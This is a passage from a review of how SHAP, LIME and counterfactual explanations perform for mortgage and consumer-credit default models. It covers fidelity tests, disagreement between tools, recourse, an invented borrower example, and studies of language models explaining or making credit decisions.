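*Explaining Mortgage Defaults Using Shap and Lasso* (2024) tests whether the main drivers of default depend on the type of model. It covers mortgages in a large emerging market, whereas most earlier research concerned richer countries. It applies SHAP to five kinds of tree-based model and also uses logistic regressions with LASSO, which sets the weights of less useful features to zero. Loan characteristics and the state of the economy mattered most, although the borrower's demographics were important too. These findings held for two ways of sampling the data.

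This agreement makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of one algorithm. But it covers only broad categories, so loan characteristics could be the most important category in every model even if the interest rate mattered more than the loan-to-value ratio in some models and less in others.

Some influences on default do not appear in the loan file at all. A hurricane or the decline of a local industry can cause many borrowers in one area to default together. Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, added an effect for place and time to a boosted-tree model. In log-odds, such a model has the form

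$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=F(x)+b(t,s)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the output of the trees for a borrower with features $x$, and $b(t,s)$ is an estimated effect that varies with time $t$ and location $s$. Loans close together in place and time have similar values of $b$.

Kündig and Sigrist fitted the model to 538,942 Freddie Mac mortgages, of which 35,923 defaulted. They found strong interactions between features, strong nonlinear effects, and sizable effects of place and time. The model was only slightly more accurate than linear models for individual loans, but around the 2008 financial crisis its predictions of average portfolio losses were almost $1 billion more accurate.

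An explanation of $F(x)$ alone would leave out the effect of place and time. In a model without $b$, the trees could still capture part of a local shock through features correlated with it, and a Shapley explanation would then attribute that part to those features. Two models could therefore predict nearly the same probability of default for a borrower, but one explanation would attribute the risk to the loan and the other to the region.

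### The main drivers and the economics of default

*Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reviews economists' two main theories of why borrowers stop paying. One is that borrowers choose to default because they have negative equity, meaning they owe more than the property is worth. This is often called strategic default. The other is that an event such as losing a job leaves them unable to pay.

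Later research suggests that most borrowers with negative equity who default also have trouble affording their payments. Borrowers who can afford the payments usually keep making them, even with negative equity. A borrower who loses a job but still has equity can sell the home and repay the loan. Bandyopadhyay and Scott both cite Ganong and Noel (2023), who estimated that negative equity alone caused only about 6% of defaults among borrowers who had it. An earlier estimate, based on survey data, was that about 26% of existing defaults were strategic.

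Bandyopadhyay studied 91,767 US commercial mortgages. The borrowers are firms, so the results may not apply to households. A deep neural network ranked the property's income above the loan-to-value ratio as a driver of default. This ranking held when Bandyopadhyay trained the network on data from before the 2008 crisis and tested it on data from the crisis, and again in a similar test for the COVID-19 pandemic. But logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting did not reliably reproduce it. The ranking can therefore depend on the type of model, even with the same loans.

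| Study | Mortgages | Measure of importance | Main drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvamme and colleagues | Norwegian bank customers | AUC of each series alone | Total balance, checking balance |
| Bracke and colleagues | UK mortgages | Marginal Shapley values | Loan-to-value ratio, current interest rate |
| *Explaining Mortgage Defaults Using Shap and Lasso* | Emerging market | SHAP and LASSO | Loan characteristics, state of the economy |
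| Scott | UK first-time buyers | Coefficients of a survival model | Loan-to-value ratio, income, household finances |
| Bandyopadhyay | US commercial mortgages | Importance in a neural network | Property income, then loan-to-value ratio |

These results fit the theories fairly well. The loan-to-value ratio measures how much equity a borrower has. The interest rate affects the monthly payment, but it may also partly reflect the lender's earlier judgment, because lenders charge more to borrowers they consider risky. Account balances can show that a household is running out of money.

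In the Norwegian data, the amount paid into the checking account is the most direct record of income, but it was the weakest predictor of the six series, with an AUC of 0.71 by itself. The total balance had an AUC of 0.88. These results are consistent with the theory that lost income causes default, because lost income may also reduce the balance.

The drivers found in a study also depend on the features in its data. Negative equity could not appear in any explanation of the Norwegian model, because the data contain no property values. Scott's data do not record job loss or illness after the borrower took out the mortgage, although earlier studies identified both as causes of arrears. The local unemployment rate is a partial proxy for job loss. Scott says its coefficient combines the effect of unemployment in the area with that of the individual job losses that accompany it.

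### What agreement with theory shows about one borrower

If a model's main drivers match economic theory, this is some evidence that the model has learned real patterns. It is only weak evidence that the explanation for a particular borrower is right, partly because the theories allow many results. They include both equity and income as causes of default, so a ranking with either at the top would look plausible.

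Another reason is that studies usually rank features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring the signs. In the earlier example, the model was $f=x_1-0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ is loan size, $x_2$ is income and the correlation between them is 0.9. The average absolute attributions over all borrowers are:

| Method | Loan size | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Conditional | 0.33 | 0.14 |

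Both methods rank loan size first, so a lender that checks only the main drivers against economic theory might accept either one. But the marginal attribution to income is $-0.5x_2$, while the conditional attribution is $0.225x_1-0.05x_2$. Across borrowers, the two have a correlation of −0.84, so for about 82% of people the methods disagree about whether income raises or lowers the prediction.

Theory can also be wrong about the sign of an attribution. Bandyopadhyay found that within some ranges of the loan-to-value ratio, default became more common as a property's income rose. The interpretation is that some owners who could pay chose not to because the property had lost too much value. In a model that had learned this pattern, high income could correctly receive a positive attribution, even though most people would think the sign was wrong.

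An explanation can also agree with theory and describe the model correctly without identifying why a borrower is in trouble. Suppose a borrower with a high loan-to-value ratio has just lost their job, and the lender's data do not record the job loss. The model predicts a high risk of default, and the explanation correctly attributes this prediction to the ratio. But the borrower may be about to miss a payment because of the job loss.

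Conversely, a correct explanation of a model may not fit any theory. In Scott's survival model, mortgages with no recorded number of bedrooms have the largest hazard ratio (the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the risk of arrears). They make up about a tenth of the sample, and their risk is about four times that of mortgages on one-bedroom homes. A loan-to-value ratio above 90% multiplies the risk by about 1.75 relative to a ratio below 50%. The missing entry probably stands in for something else about these loans. If a default model used it the same way, a correct explanation of the model's predictions would have to give it a large attribution.

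## Tests of explanation tools on consumer credit data

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real borrower, but analysts can check whether an explanation's implications hold. If a tool identifies four features as the reasons for a refusal, the model should usually refuse other applicants with the same values on those features, and improving those values should lower the predicted risk. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used checks like these to test explanation tools for consumer lending. The study, first published in 2022, was a collaboration between FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research center, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford.

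### Data, models and tools

The data came from one of the three national US credit bureaus and covered credit cards, not mortgages. The researchers selected people who applied for a card between November 2011 and May 2012. They predicted whether each person would go bankrupt or seriously default on any credit card within 24 months of opening the new one, as about 15% did. They split the sample of just over 600,000 people evenly between training and testing. They used 652 features for each person, such as past delinquencies, card balances and recent credit applications, but did not use credit scores or income estimates.

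The researchers built two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with 44 of the features. They also built two complex models, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, with all 652. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.82 and the XGBoost model 0.87.

Seven companies supplied explanation tools: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. LIME generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs the default-prediction model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. It uses the linear model's weights to explain the original prediction.

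Blattner and colleagues tested explanations of refusals on a sample of 3,000 applicants whose probability of default, as predicted by the XGBoost model, was above a cut-off of 10%. Five company tools and four open-source tools each named four features for every applicant. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools chose the features with the largest positive attributions, which raised the predicted risk most. The other two chose those with the largest attributions, positive or negative.

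The study judged the tools on fidelity (whether the features they identified were related to the refusal), consistency (whether different tools identified the same features) and usability (whether a tool could show a refused applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year).

### Fidelity

Blattner and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways. The nearest-neighbor test finds another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checks whether the model also refuses that person. If the model approves many of these neighbors, something other than the four features must have mattered. The perturbation test changes the four features, in the applicant's favor where possible, and records how far the predicted probability of default falls. Four randomly chosen features provide a benchmark for both tests.

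| How the tool chose features | Neighbors approved, complex models | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Neighbors approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

For the complex models, the SHAP tools that used positive attributions did well on both tests. Changing the features they selected also lowered the predicted risk more than changing the four features most closely correlated with those. LIME did little better than random selection.

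The two SHAP tools that ignored the sign did much worse than the other four on the nearest-neighbor test. For those two, the complex models approved 15% to 24% of the neighbors, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. This is likely because a tool that ignores the sign can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favor as a reason for refusal. Whether a tool came from a company or was open-source made no significant difference.

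Even the best explanations only partly accounted for refusals based on a complex model. Changing the four features named by the better SHAP tools brought an average of 13% of applicants below the cut-off. Blattner and colleagues note that changing four features out of hundreds can have only a limited effect, and that some applicants started far above the cut-off.

### When fidelity tests disagree

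For the logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME on the nearest-neighbor fidelity test but worse on the perturbation fidelity test.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common fidelity tests can give conflicting results even when they are calculated perfectly. The sufficiency test keeps only the features an explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays high. The comprehensiveness test removes those features and checks whether the prediction falls.

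For example, suppose that a model adds 10 percentage points of risk if a borrower is in arrears, has a high loan-to-value ratio, or both. It adds another 3 points for frequent overdrafts. A borrower has all three problems, and we compare an explanation that names only the arrears with one that names only the overdrafts:

| Feature named | Added risk if only this feature is kept | Fall in risk if only this feature is removed |
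|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 10 points | 0 points |
| Overdrafts | 3 points | 3 points |

The explanation that names the arrears scores better on sufficiency, and the one that names the overdrafts scores better on comprehensiveness. The Shapley values are 5 points each for the arrears and the loan-to-value ratio and 3 for the overdrafts. A tool that reported only a feature with the largest Shapley value would therefore do well on sufficiency but fail on comprehensiveness.

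The nearest-neighbor test resembles sufficiency, because it holds the named features fixed while the others vary. The perturbation test is closer to comprehensiveness. Like marginal Shapley values, it changes the named features without changing the features correlated with them, so it probably favors marginal values over conditional ones. The simulations of Aas and colleagues were biased the other way, toward conditional values.

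Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender must justify its choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. Their main example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons for a refusal. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and reports the feature groups with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a fidelity test that always gives its highest score to the reasons this procedure selects, so a lender could not use that score as evidence that the reasons were right.

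### Usability

A tool can identify the reasons for a refusal without showing the applicant how to get approved. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for a few changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant accepted within 12 months. They then entered the changes into the model and compared them with the changes that people in the data had made over a year.

For the logistic regression, the suggested changes got 80% of applicants approved on average. One tool reached 100% with four changes per applicant, but 52% of its changes were larger than any in the data. For the XGBoost model, the average was 36%. The most successful tool reached 98% but suggested an average of 235 changes per applicant.

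The features that explained a refusal often differed from those that a tool suggested changing. For the XGBoost model, the two lists typically had one feature in common, and for 37% of applicants they had none. This fits the theoretical result of Bilodeau and colleagues that Shapley values do not necessarily show what a borrower should change.

An earlier workshop paper with the same title (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether lenders could make a model fairer by dropping the features that explanation tools had identified as causing disparities between racial and ethnic groups. The resulting models were often much less accurate and no fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better.

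FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, concludes that no single tool was best for every regulatory task. It also concludes that lenders can test tools systematically without knowing the true explanations. That seems right for comparing tools, but Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't confirm that a tool has identified the most important features.

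### From credit cards to mortgages

Some of these results should also apply to mortgages. For example, a tool that ignores the sign of an attribution can give a misleading reason for refusing any kind of loan. The exact numbers are less likely to apply.

Credit card debt is not secured by a property, so the models' inputs did not include a loan-to-value ratio. They also did not include income. The perturbation test could be less reliable for mortgages, because changing the loan size without also changing the loan-to-income ratio produces an impossible record.

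The Norwegian mortgage model had 28 features, closer to the 44 in the simple credit card models than to the 652 in the complex ones. Four features may therefore explain more of a refusal in the mortgage model than in the complex credit card models. But a mortgage lender may have too few applicants for the nearest-neighbor test. Blattner and colleagues could search hundreds of thousands of people for a close match, whereas the Norwegian test set had only 1,921 customers.

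The study also did not test two things that matter to a mortgage lender. The researchers could not test how lenders translate features into the standard reasons given to applicants, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features from the companies. The SHAP tools used the standard software, so the study did not test the conditional estimators that Aas and colleagues recommend.

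### Agreement between SHAP and LIME

Two tools can name different reasons for the same refusal. For the complex models, two SHAP tools that used positive attributions shared 1.8 of their four features on average, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. The averages that Blattner and colleagues report imply that a SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared about 0.35. For the logistic regression, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

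Grouping related features increased agreement among the better SHAP tools, but by less than Blattner and colleagues suggest when they say that much of the disagreement disappears. Sorting the features into 14 categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, raised agreement from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. Sorting them into only four types of loan product raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories the tools would often agree by chance.

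Later studies compared which features SHAP and LIME rank highest across many applicants. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. In a smaller dataset of German loans, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods.

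Some of this disagreement can occur even when both methods are correct. LIME's weights measure how the prediction responds to small changes in the inputs, which Shapley values do not. In a linear model that depends heavily on the loan-to-value ratio, an applicant with an average ratio gets a marginal Shapley value of zero for it, but LIME would still give it a large weight.

Pratama and Tseng also found that the SHAP values for income had the same sign for only 53% of applicants, which they describe as close to a coin flip. This is weak evidence of instability, because even in a stable linear model the sign depends on whether the applicant's income is above or below average.

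### Equally accurate models

A lender often has several models that predict about equally well, and the choice among them can change the reasons given to an applicant. In the FinRegLab data, the XGBoost model and the larger neural network had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86. When the same SHAP tool explained both models' predictions for the same applicant, only 30% of the named features matched on average, or about 1.2 out of four.

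*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the SHAP explanations of pairs of models that made the same prediction. Across 93,510 comparisons on 20 datasets, the two models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of cases and had none in common in 8.0%. When one model was linear and the other used trees, at least one feature differed in 87.6% of cases. Running TreeSHAP ten times on one model gave identical results, so the differences came from the models, not sampling noise. These figures are shares of comparisons between models, so they don't show how many of one lender's applicants would get different reasons.

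Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit data to compare explanations of their fitted model with explanations of the true model that generated the data. The leading feature group differed for 6.8% of applicants. Changing the comparison population had a larger effect, switching the leading group from missed payments to revolving credit for 11% of applicants and the other way for 5%. A lender could therefore change the main reason for at least 16% of these applicants without changing the model.

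Two models that make the same predictions can need different explanations. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case in the data. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An explanation tool that gave the same reasons for both would have hidden this difference.

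### Retraining and rare defaults

Explanations can also change over time even when the model's accuracy does not. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) followed credit models over several years. The AUC of the XGBoost models stayed between about 0.63 and 0.66, but their SHAP rankings shifted. A lender that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change. Some of the shift may have been correct, because the causes of default can change.

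SHAP rankings seem to be least stable in the middle. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared the rankings from different XGBoost models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks, while those in between often moved considerably. If the same is true of explanations for single applicants, the first reason given for a refusal would be more dependable than the third or fourth.

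Rare defaults also give a model few examples to learn from. A common remedy, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of the rare outcome by blending real ones. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) tested how SMOTE affects the stability of explanations. The clearest drop was in data on employee turnover, where 16.1% of employees had left. SMOTE raised a random forest's F1 score, which measures how well it identifies the rare cases, from 0.17 to 0.33, but an index of the explanations' stability fell from 0.94 to 0.77.

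This is only indirect evidence about mortgages. Mortgage default is usually rarer than 16%, so modelers have more reason to rebalance their data, but they may use a different method. Kvamme and colleagues, for example, dropped many customers who had kept paying, which avoids artificial records but leaves the model fewer real ones to learn from.

### Language models as explainers

A list of attributions is hard to read, so some researchers have proposed using large language models to explain credit decisions. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features, then selected 500 test cases for the language models to explain.

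In the easier task, the language models received the features already ranked by importance and had to return them in the same order. They made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of a delinquency feature. This shows that they can copy a list reliably, but Geng and colleagues asked only for the feature names, so the task didn't test whether the models can describe a list faithfully in prose.

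In the harder task, the language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted probability but no attributions. They had to name the four most important features. The table gives the average share that matched the reference explanation, first without examples and then after the language model had seen two worked examples:

| Language model | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20%, then 52% | 21%, then 38% |
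| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6%, then 42% | 23%, then 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7%, then 18% | 10%, then 20% |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would match 17% on average, so several of these results are no better than chance. The very low figures for logistic regression may be partly due to the reference explanation, which multiplied each weight by the feature's value. A Shapley value would instead multiply the weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

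Newer language models might score higher, but even they couldn't reliably identify the reasons for a prediction from only the borrower's details and the predicted probability. Many different default models could give the same borrower the same probability for different reasons. A language model would also need the attributions, or access to the default model so that it could calculate them.

Pratama and Tseng tested whether a language model's fluent explanations stayed faithful to the attributions it was given. They gave the leading SHAP and LIME results to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked for a short explanation. In the case they audited, an applicant who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the predicted probability of default was 94%.

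The text read well but was mostly wrong. It said that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing had increased the risk, although the attributions to all three were negative. Of the four directions Pratama and Tseng could check, only the one for home ownership status was correct. The text also omitted the loan size, which had by far the largest attribution.

This case shows that giving a model the correct attributions doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. One case from a small model doesn't show how often such errors occur, and a current model might well avoid them. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the text names only features the model was given, states the direction of each one's effect correctly and includes the most important feature. If the text fails, the lender can use a standard template instead.

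Even a faithful text explanation can omit something important. In the same data, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs under SHAP, although it was one of the strongest predictors in a logistic regression. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the loan grade, a rating that already reflects previous defaults. An applicant could receive a correct explanation that the grade raised the predicted risk without learning that an old default had lowered the grade.

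Other researchers have used language models to make the credit decision itself. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared three language models with a boosted-tree model. The language models relied on many of the same main features as the boosted-tree model, but their SHAP values were spread more widely across features and, for some features, showed an effect in the opposite direction.

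*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small language models as underwriters on real US mortgage applications. It compared versions of the same application that placed the property in either a minority or a White neighborhood. When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority neighborhood. The difference was statistically significant in 8 to 14 of the 15 combinations of state and minority group, depending on the model. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, but in New York it gave an average of 3.47 reasons per refusal in Hispanic neighborhoods and 2.56 in White ones. An audit of its decisions alone would have missed this disparity.

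## How a wrong explanation can change what lenders and borrowers do

An automatic decision depends only on the score, so a wrong explanation does harm only if somebody acts on it. Refused applicants may use the explanation to decide what to change before applying again. An underwriter may use it to decide whether to override the model, and a servicer to decide what to offer a customer in difficulty. Validators review explanations before they approve a model, and analysts use them to look for the causes of unequal outcomes between groups.

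### One borrower and three decisions

Nora, the borrower in this example, is invented, as are her lender and all the figures. The lender's default model has three feature groups and adds up their effects. Each $1,000 of card debt above the average adds 0.5 percentage points to the predicted probability of default, each percentage point of the loan-to-value ratio above the average adds 0.2, and each $1,000 of savings above the average subtracts 0.25. The average prediction is 3%, and Nora's is 12%.

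| Feature group | Average | Nora | Correct attribution | Wrong attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | $4,000 | $16,000 | +6 points | −1 point |
| Savings | $8,000 | $12,000 | −1 point | +6 points |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 70% | 90% | +4 points | +4 points |

The lender's software has swapped the labels on card debt and savings, so the wrong explanation shows card debt lowering Nora's risk and savings raising it. Both explanations add up to 9 points, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Because the three groups are independent and do not interact, marginal and conditional values agree, and there is no doubt about which explanation is correct. In the Norwegian data, by contrast, two methods gave one feature group opposite signs.

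The lender refuses Nora, who can spare $500 a month and plans to apply again in eight months. If she used that $4,000 to pay down her cards, her predicted risk would fall from 12% to 10% and the lender would accept her. But she has read that her savings were the problem, so she adds the $4,000 to them instead. Her predicted risk falls only to 11%, and the lender refuses her again. She has also paid eight months of interest on card debt she could have reduced. She might even put her daily spending on her cards to save faster, since the explanation shows card debt in her favor. Every $1,000 shifted this way would raise her predicted risk by a quarter of a point.

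Suppose Nora paid off $10,000 of card debt last week, but her credit file does not show it yet. An underwriter who reviews the refusal with the correct explanation would probably ask about the cards first, and the updated balance would lower the prediction to 7%. With the wrong explanation, the underwriter would ask for savings statements, find nothing to correct and let the refusal stand.

The underwriter could make the opposite mistake if Nora has not paid off any debt. The underwriter sees that the explanation attributes the risk to her above-average savings, concludes that the prediction is wrong, and approves a loan whose predicted risk really was 12%.

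Some evidence suggests that highlighted figures steer loan officers in this way. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that officers focus on a few striking figures, such as large jumps in cash flow, and treat them as "red flags" that show where to gather more information. The officers were worse than a machine-learning model at processing the figures, so their advantage was in gathering this extra information. An explanation that highlights the wrong figure could waste that advantage by leading them to look in the wrong place.

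Suppose Nora did get the mortgage. Two years later, a servicer's model gives her a 12% chance of default, and its software has the same labeling error. Her card payments take up too much of her income each month, so a lasting cut in her mortgage payment might help. A servicer who thought the problem was her savings might instead offer a short pause in mortgage payments so that she could rebuild her savings, but she would still have the card payments when the pause ended. The servicer may well ask Nora about her spending before offering anything, which would give them both a chance to notice the mistake.

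### Approving a model and looking for unequal treatment

A validator's decision affects the whole portfolio. If every explanation contained the labeling error, card debt would appear to make borrowers safer, and the validator would probably reject a sound model. It would be worse if the error led the validator to approve a bad one. A model might have learned that card debt is a good sign, perhaps because past lenders gave large card limits only to safe customers. Swapped labels could make its explanations look sensible, and the validator might approve it. The wrong explanations would not change any of the scores they explained, but the bad model would then score every future applicant.

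The validator can easily catch this error by raising the card debt in some records, running the model again and checking whether the predicted risk rises.

A wrong explanation can make unequal outcomes harder to investigate. *Shapley values and fairness*, by Giudici and Neelakantan, used 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017, about 8% of them from Black applicants and the rest from White applicants. They trained models to predict which applications lenders would refuse, then calculated each feature's share of the model's total Shapley values. In a random forest trained on the whole sample, race had the smallest share of the seven features, at about 3%. They then split the sample at the median loan amount and trained a new forest on each half. Race's share was 91% in the forest for large loans and 1% in the forest for small loans.

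Giudici and Neelakantan conclude that the overall figure had hidden a racial bias in large loans. An analyst who saw only the 3% might have closed the investigation, and one who saw only the 91% might have misread it as the proportion of refusals that race caused. The 91% is race's share of one model's attributions, and race may partly have stood in for credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, which the model did not have. The share also depended on the type of model. In a logistic regression trained on the whole sample, race had a share of 34%, the largest of any feature.

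A lender could therefore change its model, change its lending policy or do nothing, depending on which explanation it uses. Even acting on the explanation may not help, as Blattner and colleagues found when they dropped features to make credit card models fairer.

### Why a correct attribution is not advice

The correct explanation would have helped Nora more than the wrong one, but it would not have shown her how to get the loan. It explains the gap between her score of 12% and the average of 3%, although she only needs to lower her score to 10%. Her loan-to-value ratio is the second-largest reason for her high score. Lowering it from 90% to 80% would be enough, but on a $300,000 home that means finding another $30,000 for the deposit. Saving another $8,000 would also get her accepted. Savings would not be on her list of reasons, however, because they counted in her favor.

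*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) uses the phrase "reasons without recourse" for explanations that list important features but give the applicant no way to win approval by changing them. Some of these features, such as age, can't be changed, while changing others doesn't alter the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a model never approves anyone aged 60 or over, so an applicant of that age would be denied the loan no matter how much they saved.

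Their alternative scores each feature by the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval. In their invented model, the lender rejects an applicant with three existing loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same applicant with two loans or with none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes lead to approval, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0.

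Cheon and colleagues tested standard explanations on data about home-equity credit, which is borrowing secured on a home. They found that 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations named no feature that could win approval if changed alone. Some applicants might still have succeeded by changing two features together, and the percentages come from running models on a dataset, not from following refused borrowers. Even so, they suggest that a refused homeowner should not treat the main reasons for a refusal as instructions for getting approved.

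### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's features that would have led to a different decision. For example, the lender could tell Nora, "If your card debt had been $12,000, we would have approved the loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that the change should ideally be as small as possible.

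A counterfactual explanation has several advantages over an attribution. It includes the size of the change needed for approval, works for any model and does not require the lender to reveal how the model works. The lender can also check it by running the model once on the changed record. That check would have caught the error in Nora's case, because adding $4,000 to her savings would not have led to approval.

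Difficulties begin when an applicant tries to act on a counterfactual explanation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind such explanations and finds similar problems in the lists of principal reasons that US lenders send to refused applicants.

The first assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. An applicant who needs a higher income might take a better-paid job. But if the model also uses length of employment, the new job resets it, and the lender may refuse the applicant again despite the higher pay. An applicant who waits for a raise in their current job improves both features, and may need a smaller raise than the one in the counterfactual.

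Lenders also assume that they can compare changes in different features by looking at their data. A common method divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of borrowers from the middle value:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_j\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's actual record and $x'$ is the changed one. The nearest counterfactual is the approved record with the smallest $d$. Suppose that in Nora's case the MAD is $2,000 for card debt, $5,000 for savings and 10 percentage points for the loan-to-value ratio:

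| Change that would win approval | Distance | Money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Card debt down by $4,000 | 2.0 | $4,000 |
| Savings up by $8,000 | 1.6 | $8,000 |
| Loan-to-value ratio down by 10 points | 1.0 | $30,000 |

A lender using the method would recommend the larger deposit, by far the most expensive option for her. Another lender with different data could recommend paying off the cards. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure how much money, effort or time a change takes, but that varies between people, and the lender generally doesn't know it.

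A further assumption is that the loan is the applicant's only concern. An applicant who needs a new employer's health insurance will not stay in an old job to lengthen an employment record. An explanation that mentions only income and debt can also fail, because the applicant may not realize that changing jobs would hurt the next application.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the decision is a simple yes or no. A lender may retrain its model before the applicant returns. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise, so an applicant who made the changes would get the loan under the old model. A mortgage lender might hesitate to promise this, because house prices and interest rates can change a lot in a year. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favors people with two to four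 years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would do worse. The change needed for approval at a high interest rate might also differ from the one needed for a low rate. The lender chooses which rate to explain, and could choose the most profitable one.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe the first of these problems in *Algorithmic Recourse*, which is that counterfactuals show what people would need to change to be approved, but not how to change it. They propose finding the smallest set of actions that would lead to approval after accounting for the consequences of each action. For example, paying off a card from savings changes two of Nora's features. Each $1,000 takes off 0.5 points by reducing her card debt but adds 0.25 by reducing her savings, so she would need to use $8,000, twice the amount her card counterfactual implied.

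Recommending actions to a borrower requires a causal model of their circumstances, which lenders rarely have. Some researchers instead train the default model so that refused applicants have a realistic route to approval. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes several such methods, including one designed to make the route equally hard for different groups.

A useful counterfactual can still explain a decision poorly. Suppose that a model penalizes an applicant heavily for race and slightly for card debt. Paying off a card might be enough to win approval, so the counterfactual would mention only the card. The applicant would get the loan and never learn about the discrimination. Barocas and colleagues therefore treat principal reasons as a way to justify a decision and counterfactuals as a guide for the next application. It seems reasonable for a lender to give both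 kinds of explanation.

Applicants do not always prefer counterfactuals. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) compared loan applications with online advertising and found that counterfactuals were less popular with users than with academics. According to the research review in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after bad news, but one that doesn't fit the person's needs may be worse than a list.

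*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked 41 people to judge counterfactuals in realistic credit scenarios over two days. It proposes that people first rule out changes they find unacceptable, such as taking a master's degree to get a loan, and then compare the sizes of the remaining changes, giving some features more weight than others. This account is closer to Nora's problem than a single distance formula is. But the participants did not have to carry out the changes they judged.

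### Trust and the quality of decisions

Many experiments on explanations in lending measure what people think of the system. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) uses a questionnaire about automated loan decisions in which people rate, among other things, whether the explanations are reasonable and whether they trust the system to make good decisions. *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) studied whether people felt adequately informed and considered the system trustworthy. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) simulated loan approvals on a website and found that interactive explanations increased users' engagement and confidence.

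Such studies help a lender predict how customers will react, but they can't show whether the reaction is justified. Nora could give her lender the highest ratings for clarity and trustworthiness, because her wrong explanation reads just as well as the correct one.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured decisions directly. They recruited 288 people online, most with little experience of lending, and assigned them to six groups. One group worked without AI, one saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the other four also saw an explanation based on similar cases, important features, rules or counterfactuals. After a practice round with feedback, each person accepted or rejected eight loan requests and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

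Explanations based on important features, the kind closest to Shapley values, multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.4. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.035) at the study's threshold of 0.01, which was set to account for testing several hypotheses. Counterfactual explanations multiplied the odds by about 1.5, which was also not significant. The AI's stated confidence had a much larger effect on behavior. When it was high, the odds that people followed the AI's prediction were about 3.4 times as great.

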